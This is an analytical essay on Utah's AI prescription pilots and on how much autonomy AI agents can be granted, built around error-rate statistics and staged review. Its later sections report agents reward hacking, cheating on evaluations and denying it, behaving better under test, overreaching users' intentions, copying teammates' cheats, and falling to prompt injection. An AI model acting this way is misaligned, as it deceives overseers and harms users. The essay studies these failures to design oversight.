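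Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean harm either. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the disagreements so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had assessed those risks itself, and it would learn of a hospital admission only if somebody connected it to the renewal and told the company.

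To measure harm, researchers would have to follow patients for several weeks after renewal, count events such as bleeding, falls and hospital admissions, and compare them with similar patients who renewed through a doctor's office. The comparison matters because ordinary renewals also go wrong, and because patients who can't get a renewal may be harmed by stopping their medicine. In the same update, the Office acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

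### What the phases can detect

If physicians find no serious errors in 250 cases, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. If they find none in the 1,250 cases of the first two phases, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%, which at 1,000 renewals a month would mean up to 29 serious errors a year.

The bounds for the riskiest drugs are much weaker. If one in 20 of the 1,250 patients took a blood thinner, there would be only about 62 such cases, and even if the AI made no errors in them, the upper bound on its error rate would be nearly 5%. Renewals for the same patient are also not independent trials, because the AI could repeat the same mistake about the patient's kidneys each time. The company has said that many people come back for second and third prescriptions.

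In phase three, the 5–10% sample will rarely include a serious error. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one harmful error in every 1,000, a random sample of that size would include a harmful error about once every 10 to 20 months on average.

| Share of renewals reviewed | Average time between harmful errors in the sample | Chance of seeing none in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 54% |
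| 10% | 10 months | 28% |
| 25% | 4 months | 3% |

These are the best cases, in which the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who recognises 60% of the errors in a 10% sample would find one about every 17 months, which is longer than the original agreement lasted.

Sampling is much better at detecting common problems than rare ones. In a monthly sample of 100, a drop in agreement from 97% to 90% would raise disagreements from about three to ten, which should be noticeable. A larger service would also provide more evidence at the same sampling rate, since 10% of 100,000 renewals is 10,000 reviews.

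Utah could find more harmful errors with the same number of reviews if it chose cases by risk. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners, and these account for half the harmful errors. Physicians could review all 50 and spend their other 50 reviews on a random sample of the rest. They would then see a harmful error about every two months instead of every ten. They would still need the random sample, because the state might be wrong about which renewals are riskiest.

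A low error rate among honest patients does not show how the software would respond to someone trying to deceive it. According to the state's update, outside testers hired to attack the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and noted that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. But a person who finds a trick that works can use it repeatedly and tell others.

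### Missing records and a disputed drug list

Doctronic's AI may not have access to a patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but it can't reliably show whether the patient's blood pressure has fallen too low or a blood test has revealed kidney disease. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require such access in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

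The Office recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and would record the reason if they declined. The Office mainly argued that many existing renewals involve no better information. Covering doctors often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate in the memo.

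The comparison with existing practice is fair but has limits, which the memo acknowledges. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Old records are also most useful in long-term treatment, because the danger is often a gradual change.

The Office also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a record would matter most. Yet the same memo proposed removing flecainide from the list, a drug that treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause dangerous heart rhythms. It also proposed laboratory results and regular physician visits for patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test for those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. If these drugs need such checks, the list still included some medicines for which missing records were a serious problem.

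Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised these concerns in public. They could identify the problem by reading the list, without waiting for an error, even though clinical experts had already reviewed the list for the state and removed several drugs before launch.

### The medical board's demand and the federal question

Physicians objected from the start. In January, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board, which had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the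 drug still works.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the pilot was therefore already operating at the standard of care. It added that the board's role was advisory and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic did not meet safety benchmarks.

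This was a good reason not to suspend phase one. Suspension would have stopped the collection of evidence while a human reviewer was still protecting patients, assuming the review was working. But the board objected mainly to what would happen once that review ended, and the state's reply on that point was weaker. It said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but didn't say what result would demonstrate it. The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group, which could define the required result before the decision on phase two.

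Utah can't waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The pilot can therefore continue without the FDA deciding whether the software is a medical device that needs its authorisation. The FDA's restraint doesn't mean it has found the software safe, and the agency could still intervene.

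Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, also describes Doctronic's accountability for injuries as unclear, in a commentary that TechTarget summarises. She told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but that courts have had almost no cases about AI. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office's May memo proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. The Office was right, because insurance helps an injured patient very little if the contract denies the company's liability.

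Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after a customer or regulator has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. Results from blood pressure tablets would be little help in judging whether a patient is injecting insulin correctly, so new kinds of drugs should start again with prior review.

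### Late 2026 and the newer pilots

Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Physicians were approving every renewal, so the AI had not yet renewed a prescription without a physician's approval. If the limit really was 250 patients, the slow progress suggests that few people had used the service or that the state was not rushing to start the next phase. Separate limits for each drug class would also explain the slow progress.

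The original 12 months ended in late October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state granted an extension. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October.

The Office has started an independent review of Doctronic's results. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state also announced partnerships with outside evaluators for its clinical pilots in October. Bruce reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme. If they share their records with the evaluators, the state could check whether patients went to hospital after a renewal, which Doctronic's own reviewers usually can't see. When vetting applications, the state may now also share them with licensing boards and independent clinical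 reviewers, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us*.

Legion's pilot, approved in the spring, is narrower than Doctronic's. It covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These rules are sensible, but they work only if the patient reveals the problem and the software detects it.

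A pilot by Nolla Health goes beyond renewals by letting an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes review in advance for the first 100 patients, daily review afterward for the next 500, and then weekly review of a sample. If no serious errors were found, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 3% after the first stage and 0.5% after the first two combined. Those bounds are looser than Doctronic's, although choosing a first treatment is harder than deciding whether to continue one. Reviewing fewer patients is easier to defend for a cream than for a blood thinner, since most mistakes should be less serious. Nolla's AI can also choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs.

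Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use, a rate too low to pass Legion's first stage. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the same federal questions as its predecessors, including whether the product needs FDA review. Two other pilots had not begun by early October. August AI plans to renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercises for women.

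Arizona and Texas have similar programmes for testing AI under relaxed rules, Wyoming is preparing one, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. If four states each reviewed 250 patients in advance and found no serious errors, their combined results would lower the upper bound on the serious error rate from 1.2% to 0.3%. But the states would have to agree on what counts as a serious error, and Doctronic would have to use the same version of its software in all four.

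## How far the precedents apply to AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools. If someone asks it to deal with a customer's complaint or make a web page load faster, it decides which records to open, which commands to run and when the job is done. None of the systems described so far has this much freedom, since the retinal software only chooses between two results and even a driverless car has few controls. But regulators' decisions about those systems suggest what to ask before an agent acts without a human reviewer.

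### Seven conditions

1. The task has limits that someone can state and enforce, like the patients and the camera for which the FDA authorised IDx-DR.
2. Somebody can find out the right answer independently of the system, as the reading centre did for the retinal photographs.
3. There are enough trials for the harm at stake. By the rule of three, showing that a harm happens less than once in N cases takes about 3N cases without one.
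4. The fallback is itself safe, unlike the manoeuvre in which a Cruise car dragged a woman along the road.
5. Monitoring can detect the failure that matters. Crash counts, for example, did not reveal that Waymo's cars were passing school buses.
6. Changes to the system need new evidence if they could affect its safety.
7. Someone is liable when the system is wrong.

| Condition | Retinal screening (IDx-DR) | American credit scoring | Driverless cars (Waymo) | Utah renewals (Doctronic) |
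|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Independent right answer | Yes | For approvals only | Yes, for crashes | No |
| Enough trials | For common disease | For approvals only | Only after launch | Not yet |
| Safe fallback | Yes | Often none | Usually | Mostly |
| Relevant monitoring | No | For approvals only | Crashes, not near misses | No |
| Control of changes | Yes | Weak | Not for software | Weak |
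| Someone liable | The maker | The lender, for bad loans | The company | Unclear |

No system met all seven conditions, and monitoring was the most common weakness. Strength on one condition can partly make up for weakness on another, as IDx-DR's clinical trial does for its lack of later checks. An unbounded task is much harder to make up for, because nobody can say which trials would be representative. An unsafe fallback is also hard to make up for, because the system uses it when something has already gone wrong.

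### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month. Its agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the delivery record, and may issue one refund per order, of up to $50, to the card the customer used. The payment system enforces these limits, so the agent can't exceed them even if a customer talks it into trying.

The right answer is sometimes hard to establish. A courier's record will usually show whether a parcel arrived, but if a customer writes that a cup was cracked, the shop may never know whether it was. The best available reference standard is the judgement of two employees who apply the refund policy without seeing the agent's decision.

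Wrong refusals are harder to find than wrong payments, because a customer who should have had a refund may shop elsewhere instead of complaining. The shop can avoid this problem by letting the agent approve refunds but not refuse them, much as the mortgage software could approve loans but not reject them. Every other request goes to an employee, a safe fallback that delays the customer by perhaps a day. The AI company Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its framework for safe agents, which suggests that a company would probably want a person's approval before an agent starts cancelling subscriptions.

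Suppose the agent approves 6,000 requests a month, at an average of $30 each. If an employee's time costs $2 per check, checking every approval costs $12,000 a month. If 1% of the approvals are wrong, those errors cost only $1,800. Even with a reviewer who caught every error, checking them all would save money only if more than one approval in 15 were wrong.

The shop still needs evidence that the error rate is low. It could aim to show that fewer than 2% of the approvals are wrong.

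| Stage | Approvals | Limit per refund | Human check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 past requests | No payment | Two employees decide separately | At most 12 wrong |
| 2 | 1,000 | $50 | Prior review of each one | At most 12 wrong |
| 3 | 2,000 | $20 | Later review of each one, the next day | At most 29 wrong |
| 4 | 6,000 a month | $50 | Random sample of 300 a month | At most 8 wrong a month |

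In the first three stages, the pass mark keeps the 95% upper bound on the error rate just under 2%. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 79% chance of passing the first stage, and one that is wrong 3% of the time would almost never pass. In the last stage, if the monthly sample contains nine or more errors, the agent returns to having every payment reviewed after it is made. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, a monthly sample would have about a 97% chance of triggering that rule.

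A month is too long to wait if customers discover a trick and share it, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total payments, say $9,000 when a normal day comes to $6,000. Once the agent reaches the limit, employees handle all requests until someone has looked into why.

When the shop changes the model behind the agent, it can rerun the first stage within hours on stored requests, adding recent ones each time. If the agent makes a wrong payment, the shop loses its own money, so liability is simple and the shop has a strong reason to look for such errors. The agent meets most of the conditions because the shop designed the job to fit them.

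### An agent that changes live software

Suppose the same shop asks another agent to make its checkout page faster, and lets it change the website while customers are using it. The instruction doesn't limit what the agent may change, so the agent could shrink an image, rewrite the payment code or delete old orders from the database.

Automated tests supply some right answers, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. The number of trials needed is a bigger obstacle. If losing the database would be ruinous, the shop might want the chance of losing it to be below one in 10,000 per change. Showing that would take about 30,000 changes without such a loss, or 600 days at 50 changes a day.

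The fallback works well for some changes and badly for others. Engineers can reinstall the previous version of a web page in seconds, but they can't recall 10,000 mistaken emails. Stopping the agent halfway through reorganising a database may do more damage than letting it finish. Monitoring also catches some problems much sooner than others. Engineers notice within minutes when a page won't load, but they may not notice for months that a change has exposed customers' addresses.

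Until August 2026, the default safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was to ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced this default with an automated check for most subscription plans. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and each was shown a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), whereas the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

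The published counts also show that combining the two checks would stop few more dangerous commands than the automated check alone. The automated check let 116 through, and the testers stopped six of those.

The testers had no systems of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than engineers at work. But engineers would have to do more than six times as well to match the automated check. More seriously, the experiment doesn't measure how many safe commands the automated check blocks, which the formula for the value of review also requires. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harm to live systems, or worse, that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their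 own settings and may have used them for different work.

Even a good check leaves some risk. If an agent ran 1,000 commands a day and one in 10,000 was dangerous, a check that caught 89% of the dangerous commands would miss one about every three months. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

People overseeing AI agents may do better if they review plans instead of single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. They probably reject some plans as a matter of taste, but a plan at least shows them where the work is heading while they can still redirect it.

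A staged grant for this agent would have to widen the kinds of change it may make, as well as reduce the review.

| Stage | What the agent may change alone | Human check | Changes without a serious failure | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing live; it works on a copy | Prior review of every change | 300 | 1% |
| 2 | Text, images and layout | Later review of every change, within a day | 1,000 | 0.3% |
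| 3 | Other code, except the areas below | Random 20% sample | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Engineers review changes to payments, logins, stored data, access rights and the agent's own monitoring before they take effect, whatever the agent's record. The agent goes back a stage after one serious failure or any attempt to alter a test or a log. In the last stage, engineers read only 600 of the 3,000 changes, so the upper bound on the rate of failures that only a reader would notice is 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

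The shop can also limit the harm from each change by showing it to 1% of visitors for an hour. With 100,000 visitors a day, a change that broke the checkout would then affect about 42 people in that hour instead of 4,200. This protects against obvious breakdowns, but 42 visitors would be too few to reveal a fault that raised the share of failed payments from 1% to 3%.

These limits make part of the job as manageable as the refunds. The part they exclude still fails most of the conditions, and a thousand harmless changes to the website's text are no evidence that the agent can be trusted with the database.

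### Problems the precedents didn't have

The retinal software could not alter the reading centre's grades, but agents sometimes tamper with the test they are taking. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure it in 20 models across 25 scenarios. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

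At 0.8%, an agent that did 50 tasks a day would cheat about once every two and a half days. The rate at any one company could be much higher or lower, because 25 scenarios can't represent everybody's work. The differences between models are more informative. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, which the tracker dates six days apart, cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. A company that switches models can't assume that its evidence about the old model applies to the new one, even if the same developer made both.

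Cheating also undermines the tests that are supposed to supply the evidence. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that agents can use their tools to cheat in evaluations, and warns that this threat may grow as models get better at finding new ways to do it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. An agent's own account of its work is therefore poor evidence that it didn't cheat.

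A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations that work even when a model recognises them among the most urgent research needs. Until such evaluations exist, a clean result on test cases needs support from checks on real work, which is one reason for the refund agent's third stage.

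Agents doing open-ended tasks can fail in ways that a system with only two possible answers can't. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a more selective catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception.

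Unlike a retinal camera used to detect disease, an agent also faces attackers who look for its weak spots and hide instructions in web pages and files for it to read. In a competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models, and at least some succeeded against every model.

Anthropic commissioned outside evaluators to try 72 such attacks ten times each against three of its models with the automated check on. None succeeded. If the 720 trials were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate, but ten attempts at the same attack are far from independent. Counting each attack as one trial gives a bound of about 4%. Neither figure covers an attacker who keeps inventing new methods, and Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a researcher soon succeeded in most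 of a small number of attempts.

Copies of an agent may also all make the same mistake at once, whereas employees tend to make different ones. Agents can learn mistakes from each other too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

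When agents share their work, a thousand clean runs are weaker evidence than results from a thousand separate patients. The shop's daily limit on refunds has to cover all copies of the agent combined, and engineers who catch an agent cheating should remove the cheat from the records that other agents can read.

### Limits outside the agent

Narrow permissions, reversible actions, spending limits and complete logs address some of these problems, because they still work when the agent makes a bad decision. For example, a $50 payment limit on a refund agent holds even if the model makes a mistake or a customer tricks it.

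However, someone has to set the permissions well, and ordinary users seem to struggle with this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote rules for an agent in advance with participants who approved its actions one by one. In the first 94 people analysed, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the approvals did (confidence interval 10 to 40 points). Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The participants who approved actions still accepted 40% of the overreaching ones in the prompts they saw. These results are a reason to have a company's security staff write the rules and to enforce them in the payment system or database.

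*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tend to offer AI-based checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

Human review can be practical if it is limited to actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that held for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a person could approve the eight irreversible ones and leave the rest. But the company's own model classified the actions, and it classified each one in isolation. Fifty small edits that are each easy to undo can together produce a change that nobody knows how to reverse.

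Casper and colleagues describe proposals to group an agent's actions into bundles that someone can undo together. They also recommend running an agent's stop control outside the agent, where the agent can't tamper with it. The stop control needs the same scrutiny as a driverless car's minimal risk condition.

Complete logs let investigators reconstruct what went wrong if someone can read them. When METR (2026) investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in August, the logs contained more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

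### How much autonomy people already grant

Most people who use agents have no regulator to satisfy and decide for themselves how much to check. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people new to Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

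Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision, from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, so the study can't measure how many errors went unnoticed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Across the wider range of agents built on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were least involved where errors are probably hardest to spot. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence of how people will supervise agents in medicine or finance. The study also covers only one company's models, and some customers may review the results in ways Anthropic can't see.

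By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and users approved 97% of the permission requests they received. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners adjust their oversight to the risk and importance of the task, but also to time pressure. It warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with more authority.

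### What official bodies ask for

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance for agents. Its government launched a framework on 22 January 2026 and revised it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists four parts: limiting the risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to take responsibility. Under the framework, organisations should define points at which a person must approve, particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users have set.

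These recommendations cover several of the seven conditions, but they are guidance. Unlike IDx-DR, whose evidence the FDA checked before it went into use, an agent can start work without any authority checking the company's evidence.

In the United States, NIST started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters for liability because an injured customer first has to find out whose agent caused the harm. NIST also planned sessions on barriers to adopting AI, including in finance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Common standards would make agents easier to compare, but they don't determine how low an agent's error rate must be.

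The regulators behind the earlier precedents have been cautious. US banking agencies left agents out of their 2026 guidance on models, the FDA's scale of autonomy isn't policy, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk uses.

Three bills in Congress would regulate the models on which agents run. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in the development of advanced models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would fill a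 gap if, for example, the software agent exposed customers' data. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

However, approving a model is different from approving its use for a particular job. A government could approve a model for release, and a shop could still give it the password to a database with no backup. The amount of harm would then depend on the shop's own limits, tests and fallback.

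### Whether agents should have this authority

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. It defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and favors agents that leave people some control.

The precedents don't refute this position, because each system worked within limits that somebody had set in advance, as does the refund agent. The definition would cover an agent that can run any code on the live website, which also has the weakest case under the seven conditions. The claim that risk rises with every bit of control people give up is harder to accept, because Waymo's injury record and the experiment with dangerous commands both suggest that replacing a weak human check with a better automatic one can reduce the risk.

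Others think required review mainly delays the benefits. According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), Anthropic wants policymakers to focus on enabling people to intervene instead of imposing rigid controls. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains from fewer controls, but review does slow work down. Its business customers who adopted the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes, though more changes don't necessarily mean better software.

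How much the delay matters depends on the job. The refund agent's first three stages would cost the shop about $10,000 in employees' time, less than the agent would save in a month afterward. The software agent's 86 days of staged checks are a bigger burden, but a small one compared with losing the database. The argument against delay is strongest when people would otherwise go without the service, like the patients with diabetes who weren't getting their eyes examined at all.

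Casper and colleagues support autonomy in stages, "earned rather than granted by default", and acknowledge that regulation lags behind how companies grant it. This position fits the precedents best, as long as someone defines what an agent must do to earn autonomy. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has phases but no pass marks for moving between them. If a company gives its agent more autonomy after three months without complaints, but hasn't checked a sample of the work, it may not know whether the work was correct.

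Frequent updates make the staged approach harder to carry out. If the shop replaced the software agent's model every two months and restarted the process each time, no model would complete the 86 days. Counting the old model's record toward the new one's 86 days would mean relying on evidence about a different system. A workable compromise is to rerun stored cases and repeat a short period of full review after every update, and to always have a person review the agent's most dangerous changes before they take effect.
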